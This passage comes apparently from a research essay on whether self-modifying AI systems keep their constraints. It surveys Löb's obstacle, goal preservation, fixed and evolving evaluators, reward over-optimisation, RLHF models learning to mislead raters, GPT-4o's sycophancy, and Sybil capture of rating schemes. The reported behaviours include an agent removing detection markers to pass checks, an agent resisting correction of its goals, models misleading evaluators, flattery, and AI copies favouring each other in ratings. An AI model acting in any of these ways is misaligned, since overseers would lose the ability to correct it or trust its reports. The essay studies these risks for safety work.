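Here $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\Box_T$ means "$T$ proves that". Löb's theorem shows that if a consistent theory $T$, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", then $T$ also proves $P$. So a theory that proved the line above would also prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. A sound theory cannot do this, so the system has no general way to approve a successor that reasons just as it does.

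A Gödel machine faces this problem when replacing its proof searcher. In response to the worry that later rewrites could be destructive, Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of the first rewrite already covers every rewrite it leads to. That is correct if the machine can find such a proof. But the later rewrites will rest on proofs that the machine would have to accept as valid before seeing them.

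One workaround is to give the current system a stronger theory that assumes everything $T$ proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses $T$. That successor can approve only a system with an even weaker theory, so a system that starts with 100 levels of trust can be replaced only 100 times this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for constructions that avoid this decline. In one of them, the level of trust is an unspecified number $\kappa$, and what a successor proves about $\kappa$ counts as true for $\kappa-1$, so every version can use the same theory. They considered this only a partial solution and left open how a system that reasons with probabilities should decide on changes to itself.

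Too much trust causes a different failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, no matter when. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it leaves the job to that version. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) names the wider problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot work out exactly what a character cleverer than the author would do. Similarly, a system cannot predict each action of a more capable successor, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. The paper reviews attempts to justify that trust with formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real systems to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but used them because they were the best available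 model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

The obstacle limits only what a system can prove about its own standard of proof. Outsiders may use a stronger theory than the system does, though they have no proof that their own theory is sound either. If a separate component that people have checked can block an action, nobody needs to trust a successor's reasoning about that action.

### When would an agent keep its goals?

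Even without a proof that its successors are safe, a system might choose not to change its goals. The usual argument is that an agent that wants something will want its future self to go on wanting it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this holds. They modelled an agent that can replace its own utility function, or the policy by which it chooses actions, at any step. What it does with this power depends on how it values the future:

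| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects future actions to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy | Adopts a goal that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Has no preference about changing itself, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

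They give the example of a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic version uses the command because its future self will give every outcome full utility. The realistic version predicts that this future self would lose more games. Its current utility function rates that as worse, so it doesn't use the command.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action $a_k$ after a history $h$ is

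$$Q_t(h, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}\right]$$

where $u_t$ is the current utility function, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}$ is the value, still by the current function, of what the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ will go on to do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with the best policy by this measure, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original goals, in the situations it actually reaches. Bill Hibbard, whose early proposal for open-source AI came up above, had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not change its utility function if it modified itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

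The theorem applies only to an agent that plans perfectly and knows how each change would affect it. It also does not cover an agent that keeps its goals but tampers with what it observes, for instance by hacking the chess program to report wins. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the model poorly because an outer loop keeps whichever agents score well, so an agent could lose a goal it would have chosen to keep.

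If the designers of a realistic agent got its original utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it, as Everitt and colleagues point out. It may also modify itself to stop learning what people want, if learning would change its current goals. A system that keeps a constraint for its own reasons may therefore keep its designers' mistakes just as reliably.

### Putting the judge out of reach

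The practical substitute for a proof is a part that the system cannot change. Hyperagents, for example, keeps its evaluator and test tasks fixed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the fixed part should include an evaluator. In its scheme for self-improving robots, an internal checker decides which changes to keep, and the robot may improve the checker too. If the checker judged changes to itself, it could learn to meet its own standard without getting any better. The scheme therefore adds an outside evaluator, which consists of a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the system cannot read, train on or modify.

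*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent built this way. A protected core, the kernel, runs each solution in a separate sandbox and does not rely on the agent's own account of what it ran. Because the agent no longer supplies the evidence, this addresses the weakness that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent exploited when it removed the markers. The kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its own files, and it holds back changes with suspiciously large gains for review. Even so, two of the operator's tests were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed, despite being protected from edits.

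### SAHOO

In *SAHOO* ("Safeguarded Alignment for High-Order Optimization Objectives"), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried fixed checks on a system that repeatedly revises its answers. In each cycle, the model Qwen3-8B answers a task, the checks assess the answer, and the results go into the prompt for the next attempt. The paper describes no change to the model's weights, so this is a much weaker form of self-modification than an agent rewriting its own code.

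The main check is a Goal Drift Index, which measures how far the current answer has moved from the first one:

$$\mathrm{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}}$$

The first term compares numerical representations of the two answers' meaning. The second compares recent answers as a group with the earlier ones, the third covers features such as length and layout, and the fourth covers vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a limit of 0.44 using a small calibration run in which people had labelled examples of drift.

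Other checks test explicit constraints, such as whether code is valid Python or whether an answer invents facts. If an answer breaks a constraint, the next prompt lists the violation and asks the model to fix it. The loop stops when drift passes the limit, when the risk of losing earlier gains grows too high, when quality levels off, when an answer's constraint score falls to zero, or after at most 20 cycles. They ran it on 63 tasks in each of three areas:

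| | Code | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, first to last | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.689 to 0.805 |
| Mean drift (limit 0.44) | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Share of constraints kept | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Violations | 0 | 170 | 0 |

Constraints held where a program could check them exactly and failed where the check needed judgement, which is a believable pattern. Of the 170 violations, 91 were invented facts and 48 were overconfidence.

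It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards had any effect. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same loop without them, and only suggest that it would probably have drifted more. The quality scores fed into each new prompt come from comparing answers with a reference solution, which a system working on new problems would not have. The paper also gives inconsistent figures. It reports that 27.5 percent of tasks converged in one place and 91.5 percent in another, and gives the size of the calibration set as both six tasks and 18. It counts 3,780 cycles, which is the full 20 for all 189 tasks, although most tasks supposedly converged after about nine.

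Another problem is that the index measures any change, so correcting a wrong answer counts as drift. A harmful edit can be tiny, like the line that told Hyperagents to skip certificate checks. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that staying close to the first answer doesn't help if that answer was already bad. A drift limit makes more sense as a trigger for human review than as evidence that a constraint held.

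### Evaluators that evolve

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. The system divides its search into periods called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents while the system develops challengers to it. At the end of the epoch, the challengers and the current evaluator grade a fixed set of examples, called the anchor, whose correct answers come from people or from objective tests. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it does not mix results from two standards. The program that runs the search and does the scoring stays fixed throughout.

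The paper gives several reasons for letting an evaluator change. Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no benchmark. Existing benchmarks stop being informative once agents score close to the maximum, and agents may learn to game them. A fixed evaluator may also be biased from the start. In the paper's tests, a reviewer from the comparison system, which doesn't change its evaluators during the search, accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The paper's method corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80 percent of the time, though it was less accurate overall than the comparison system's more lenient reviewer.

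The best evidence comes from coding, where independent tests check whether a solution works. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system with an evolving code reviewer solved 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for the comparison system. On Polyglot the difference was smaller, 71.7 against 69.9 percent. For paper writing, average acceptance by four AI reviewers, including the system's own, rose from 21.8 to 38.8 percent at a similar search cost. Sakana AI's reviewer, which was built separately, accepted 1 percent of the papers before and 2 percent after, well within the margin of error, and no human reviewed any of the papers.

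All these experiments measure ability, so they leave open whether a constraint would survive a change of evaluator. The case for keeping the evaluator fixed rests mostly on comparison over time. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own criteria, a higher score may only mean that it is measuring something else, and that changes to the improvement procedure can invalidate earlier checks. The anchor reduces this risk but does not remove it. If each evaluator's estimated score on the anchor may be off by $\eta$, Iacob and colleagues show that

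$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

where $Q$ is the true score on the anchor. With an error of 0.02, one replacement could make the evaluator worse by up to 0.04, and ten in a row by up to 0.4 in the worst case. Scoring every candidate on the whole anchor avoids this loss, at a higher cost.

Both approaches depend on something the system cannot edit. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can change its evaluator, but not the examples used to judge that evaluator. Zhou and colleagues also expect their evaluator to change, but they want people outside the system to extend it as new tasks arrive. Earlier versions of the system must then either take the new tests or be compared only on tests that have not changed.

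For a constraint, the second arrangement is safer, because overseers must be able to repair a faulty test without giving the system the same power. Under either arrangement, the fixed examples have to include cases where the constraint matters. An anchor made of accepted and rejected code patches would penalise a new reviewer for ignoring leaks of private data only if it included patches that people had rejected for leaking data.

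## Does human rating survive being optimised for?

In an open network of self-modifying agents, users' scores would decide which version spreads. This keeps the system within constraints only if a high score still indicates good behaviour after thousands of rounds of selection for high scores. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots, because companies already train those on people's ratings. Selecting for high ratings usually improves a system at first, but if it goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. How soon this happens depends a good deal on whether raters can check what they are rating.

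### From votes to a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They cannot do this for every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that each answer $i$ has a quality $R_i$, and that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

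$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ measures how noisy the raters are. If the answers are equally good, raters split evenly. If one is better by $2\tau$, about 88 percent of raters choose it.

Developers can then use the predicted score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A network that spreads the best-rated of many edited versions of an AI system resembles best-of-n selection, except that it selects whole versions instead of answers.

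The reward model may mispredict what raters would choose, and raters may choose something they would reject if they knew more.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the first kind of error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

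True quality rose, peaked and then fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model went on climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the distance the model had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, in this case over the answers a model might give. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

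$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at the start and $b$ how fast the reward model's errors take over. The values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$ in the first formula. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b = 1.67$, where it is 0.83 above the starting model, and it is back to zero at $d = a/b = 3.33$. For best-of-n selection the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers:

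| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

With these invented values, picking the best of 43 answers helps more than picking the best of 1,000. In the real experiments, Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data only up to 1,000 answers and then went up to 60,000, so the later data were a fair test of it. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same gain, so distances on the two curves are not comparable.

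Stronger selection causes two problems. The first is that some answers score well by luck, and picking the top scorer favours lucky answers as well as good ones. In the simple cases Gao and colleagues analysed, luck makes the gain smaller than the score suggests but never reverses it. They attribute most of the reversal to the second problem, which is answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the labelled examples, a reward model may score length itself, and a model optimised against it will then write answers longer than anybody wants.

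Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for a system capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, because the models they tested were too weak to do this.

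### Later corrections

Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

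$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

While $K$ is below $\log M$, the ratings contain information that the system has not yet used. Above that point, further optimisation gains nothing more from them and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Under this formula, doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95 percent with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. They did not use human raters either, and they list that test as future work.

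The rule matters for self-modification because ratings of early versions can support only a limited amount of later change. Fresh ratings help. Gao and colleagues calculated that if training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, quality rises by $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, going from one stage to four would raise quality from 3.1 to 7.3. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so each new batch of ratings must be as informative as the first. That may not hold if the system's later work is harder to judge.

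### When the raters themselves are wrong

Neither set of experiments could measure the second kind of error, in which people approve something bad, because both used a model in place of human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this error with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a question-answering model and a programming model, each with about 7 billion parameters, on rewards designed to imitate human judgement. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

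In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, had three minutes per question. In the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

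For question answering, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. For programming, there were too few ratings to train a reward model, so the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

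| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong on more than half of their two-option judgements, which is worse than chance.

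The evaluators' comments help explain this. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and its invented statistics looked authoritative. The programming model began writing code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests.

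The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the result. The training method itself does not explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often. They also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

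The models were small, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. People with an afternoon for each answer would surely catch more. But an open network would depend on ordinary users, who may spend much less than three minutes on an answer. Wen and colleagues point out that public ratings already come largely from anonymous, untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on each.

### The GPT-4o update

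A related problem appeared in a commercial product the following year. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

User ratings contributed to this in training. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they may have pushed the model towards sycophancy by weakening a main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too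 much on short-term feedback.

Ratings also helped the update pass its release checks. OpenAI tries promising models on a small number of users and measures thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Staff also talk to the model before launch in "vibe checks", which OpenAI says are meant to catch problems that user trials and automated tests might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*). Some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because the user trials had gone well, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts.

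So OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to decide whether the training had worked. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain why this is weak evidence in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They distinguish an audit from the signal that guides a system's development. An audit, they say, has to use tasks that played no part in development and a grader that doesn't share the mistakes of the one used in development. Of the 90 studies they found that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60 percent reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection.

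The public also caught the problem within days, as defenders of public rating can point out. It did so through users' complaints about how the model behaved in general, whereas a thumbs-up records only that one person liked one answer. An open network would therefore need more than a score. It would also need somewhere for users to describe problems and someone with the authority to act on their reports.

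OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company, and it described its assessment as early. It has not shown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data rather than the other changes.

### Persuading the rater

Raters often learn about a system's work from the system's own explanation, which gives a persuasive system an advantage. Current AI systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across almost 19,000 text conversations. In the studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a discussion in which an AI system or a person argued for it.

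The AI systems beat 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 percentage points. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation. After 43 of them trained against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate study, which used a conversation that did not ask for a donation as its baseline, an AI system raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

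The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

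The AI systems in these studies were told to persuade, and nobody was rating their conduct, so the results do not show that a rated system would use this ability on its raters. Wen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for that, because nobody told their models to mislead anyone.

Two changes to a rating scheme still look worthwhile. The first is to limit how much a system may write to its raters, which removed the AI's lead over the debaters. The second is to wait before asking for the rating. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A score collected at the end of a conversation reflects the effect at its strongest. However, a self-modifying system may have changed itself many times before a delayed rating arrives.

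### Can AI systems help the raters?

The main reply to these objections is that AI can help people rate answers. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer, two AI systems can debate it in front of a human judge, or a model can do the judging while people check only a sample.

Each kind of help has some support. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which debate beat advice from a single AI system when weak models judged stronger ones. It also cites research from 2025 in which models improved by training on scores they gave themselves, and checking worked better when a model from a different family did it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described earlier, corrected a reviewer's bias towards AI-written papers. But Wen and colleagues complained in 2024 that hardly anybody had tested such help on the subtle, misleading errors that optimisation produces.

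Zhou ran a test of that kind on model judges. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training rewarded the answers it accepted. Zhou told the model to skip most of its reasoning, which kept accuracy low, and measured accuracy with a hidden answer key. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with everything else the same, the acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy.

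Zhou then asked other models to judge the same answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, first round | Wrong answers accepted, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families that must all agree | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers had become more convincing to every judge, including those not used in training. Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse, and the panel ended up accepting 73 percent of wrong answers. According to Zhou, this happens because all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a panel of them also rewards plausibility.

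The same paper has the best recent result in favour of model judges. Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before it compared that answer with the one on show. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2 percent. A prompt that merely told it to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful had left the rate at 72 percent. A judge that really works independently can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

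$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} \le 1 - \text{judge's own accuracy}$$

This judge solved 93 percent of the problems, which put the ceiling at 7 percent. In one version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Zhou used its verdict as the training reward. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. A larger judge improved, but when it picked the best of 16 programs, its acceptance rate still exceeded the true success rate by 23 percentage points. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it can't yet judge a report, a design or a rewritten search procedure, which are closer to what a self-modifying system produces. A better judge did not make the model any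 more accurate, so the method's only benefit is a score closer to the true success rate.

Debate may do better on open-ended work, since an opponent has a reason to expose the error, but Zhou's experiments did not test this. Debate helps if the true side is easier to argue, which it may not be, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion studies could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

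Human raters could also write down their own answer first. This would take more of their time, and Zhou tried it only on models.

### Where rating holds up

Zhou's work suggests that rating is most trustworthy on tasks a model already does well, because the gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can be no larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model had room to reason and was right 84 percent of the time, the gap after training was 9 percentage points. When it was right 20 percent of the time, the gap was 74. Unfortunately, a self-improving system spends much of its effort on work it can't yet do.

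Checks that are easy to run help more than anything else. An arithmetic answer is right or wrong, and a thorough set of tests will find faults that a few quick ones miss. The programming benchmark that Wen and colleagues used had an average of 34 tests per problem, and it found faults in programs that had satisfied evaluators who wrote three to five tests. In such cases, people do more good by writing tests than by scoring results. An AI system can also game tests, as the agent that removed its detection markers did. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, although the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn.

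Rating also works when the goal is to measure the rater's own opinion, such as which of two layouts they find easier to read, because no hidden fact can make them wrong about that. But what pleases a user in the moment may not be what they would want on reflection, as the GPT-4o update shows.

Ratings are a poor way to check constraints. As in the certificate case, the output may show no sign of a violation, and few users will see a rare one. If a version leaks private data in one conversation out of 10,000, and users rate 1,000 conversations, the chance that any of them includes a leak is only about 10 percent. Even if a user notices a leak, the average rating hardly changes. On a five-point scale, one score of 1 instead of 5 in every 10,000 ratings lowers the average by 0.0004, and a slightly friendlier tone would raise it by more than that.

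A rating scheme meant to enforce a constraint should therefore not let high ratings offset violations. One confirmed report of a leak would have to block a version, however popular it was. That makes whoever confirms the reports very powerful and gives people a reason to file false ones.

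## Who can capture the rating process?

If ratings decide which version of a system spreads, whoever controls the ratings controls how the system develops. The developer wants its versions approved, and it often runs the rating process too. An outside group, such as a competitor or a political campaign, may want a version to pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. The rated system may also take part, because a network of AI agents can contain thousands of copies that can open accounts and vote. In the studies so far, a system misled honest raters. In a captured process, some raters are dishonest and some are not separate people.

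### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that, without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant, this is always possible except under conditions that no large network could meet.

A small number of false accounts can overturn a close vote. Suppose 1,000 honest raters vote 600 to 400 against a new version. If one party adds 201 false accounts that vote in favour, the version passes by 601 to 600.

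A network with no identity authority can make each account do something that uses resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. Douceur proves that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still present $\rho$ identities. If the slowest phone on the network needs an hour for the puzzle, a machine 201 times as fast can solve it for all 201 accounts in the same hour. A puzzle hard enough to stop the attacker would also shut out the phone's owner. The network must also test every account at the same time, or the attacker can reuse the machine for one puzzle after another and create accounts without limit.

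Letting members vouch for newcomers has similar problems. If a network accepts anyone whom 50 members vouch for, a group that holds 50 accepted identities can admit as many false ones as it likes. If members check newcomers at different times, even one attacker with a single slow machine can get extra accounts. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 20 groups of 50 and end up with 20 accounts.

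*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that about half of the papers it covers either recommend a trusted certifier or state the problem without solving it. Only certification could eliminate the attack completely, but it requires a central authority, which a network with no single owner is supposed to do without. That authority could refuse accounts to critics or issue extra ones to friends. Some networks depend on an authority implicitly. For example, a site that allows one vote per internet address relies on whoever hands out addresses. Douceur warned that a privacy change then proposed for internet addresses would undermine such schemes.

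Identity checks would stop the 201 false accounts in the example. They would not stop somebody from paying 201 real people to vote.

### Weighting raters by their record

Goertzel's preferred remedy is to give more weight to participants with a good record. In *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (2018), Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues describe how this might work in a network of people and AI agents. They had already designed a version for SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services.

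Members rate each other after a transaction, or endorse each other in general. In simplified form, the ratings that member $i$ receives during a period combine into

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\sum_j F_{ij}\,G_{ij}\,R_j}{\sum_j G_{ij}\,R_j}$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the rating from member $j$, between −1 and 1, $G_{ij}$ is the money behind the transaction, and $R_j$ is the rater's own reputation. The system then averages the result with $i$'s earlier reputation, weighting each by the length of time it covers, so a long record changes slowly.

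Suppose the 1,000 honest raters each have a reputation of 0.5, and the 201 false accounts, being new, have 0.05. If everyone spends the same amount, the honest votes alone give the version a score of −0.20, and the false accounts raise it only to −0.18. The attacker would need more than 2,000 accounts to turn the score positive. But if each false account spends ten times as much as an honest rater, 201 accounts are again enough. An attacker who owns the service being rated would get most of that money back.

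This is awkward for the design, because Kolonin and colleagues reject voting by financial stake on the grounds that the rich can take it over. They do recommend putting payments on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce the advantage of spending more. A network could also leave payments out of the formula, but then a rating after a real purchase would count no more than one after a token purchase.

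The rating process is also easier to capture when a few members hold most of the reputation. In their experiments, the simplest calculation gave a very few members very high reputations and left the rest at zero, so a captor would need to win over, buy or steal only a handful of accounts. Logarithms helped here too, by spreading reputation more evenly. The network must also choose a starting reputation for new members. A high one rewards creating false accounts, while a low one gives newcomers who notice a problem little say.

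Kolonin and colleagues claim that their system resists manipulation better than existing ones, but their trials tested only whether the scores looked plausible, and nobody in them was trying to cheat. On Steemit, a social network built on a blockchain, they judged that the scores matched the history of real members' interactions, although they had counted every comment as approval, whatever it said. On the Ethereum blockchain, payments were so unequal that the resulting reputations made no sense. An attacker could behave well for a year to earn a high reputation, then use it to influence an important vote.

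### AI systems that rank each other

A network can also let its AI agents do the rating. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which many AI models, called nodes, answer the same question and then compare each other's answers in pairs. The system combines the comparisons into a ranking and returns the top answer.

A node's influence depends on its reputation, which combines how often its comparisons agree with the final ranking and how often its own answer wins. New nodes must pass tests in the subjects they claim to know, and a node that performs badly loses its reputation and must retake them. A random process assigns the comparisons, and no node may judge its own answer.

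The system also looks for nodes that favour each other. It records the share of rounds, $c_{ij}$, in which node $i$ puts node $j$'s answer in the top half, and multiplies the weight by

$$e^{-\lambda \max(0,\; c_{ij}-\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is typically 1.2 times the share expected by chance and $\lambda$ is between 10 and 20. With 35 nodes, chance gives about 0.51, so $\tau$ is about 0.62. Two nodes that always favour each other would keep only 2 percent of their weight if $\lambda$ is 10. Two that do so in 60 percent of rounds would lose nothing. The formula also makes no allowance for quality, so an honest node that regularly gives high marks to an excellent one looks like a conspirator.

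On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the system answered 85.9 percent correctly, compared with 68.7 percent when the same models took a simple majority vote. Larin and colleagues also replaced some nodes with hostile ones that ranked answers at random or maliciously, and report that accuracy stayed above 70 percent with up to 30 percent of nodes hostile. That share is below the classical limit of one third for such networks, although they say the result goes beyond it.

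The developers ran these tests themselves, on questions with known answers. The results are encouraging for scattered bad nodes but much less so for a system that rates its own copies. Copies of a capable system would all pass the entry tests, because the tests measure ability, not independence. The ban on judging one's own answer works by checking which node signed it. Each copy signs with a different key, so the ban would not stop one copy from judging another's answer. Even without coordinating, copies may prefer the same answers and make the same mistakes because they were trained alike. Nodes lose reputation for departing from the consensus, so if copies become the majority, the one node that spots a violation would lose influence for reporting it.

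Larin and colleagues argue that false nodes would cost more than they earn. Their simulations support this when entry tests are expensive enough, but assume that the attacker wants the network's rewards. Someone who wants a particular version to spread may be willing to run false nodes at a loss.

A network could reduce the problem by counting all copies of a model as one rater, however many machines they run on. It would then need a reliable way to identify copies, even after they have edited themselves, which is again Douceur's identity problem.

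### What developers can do to a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, is the best-studied case of high-stakes ratings. Each vote decides a contest between two unnamed models. The site scores each model from these votes, and developers advertise their rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model on the site but made only one public. Meta had 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

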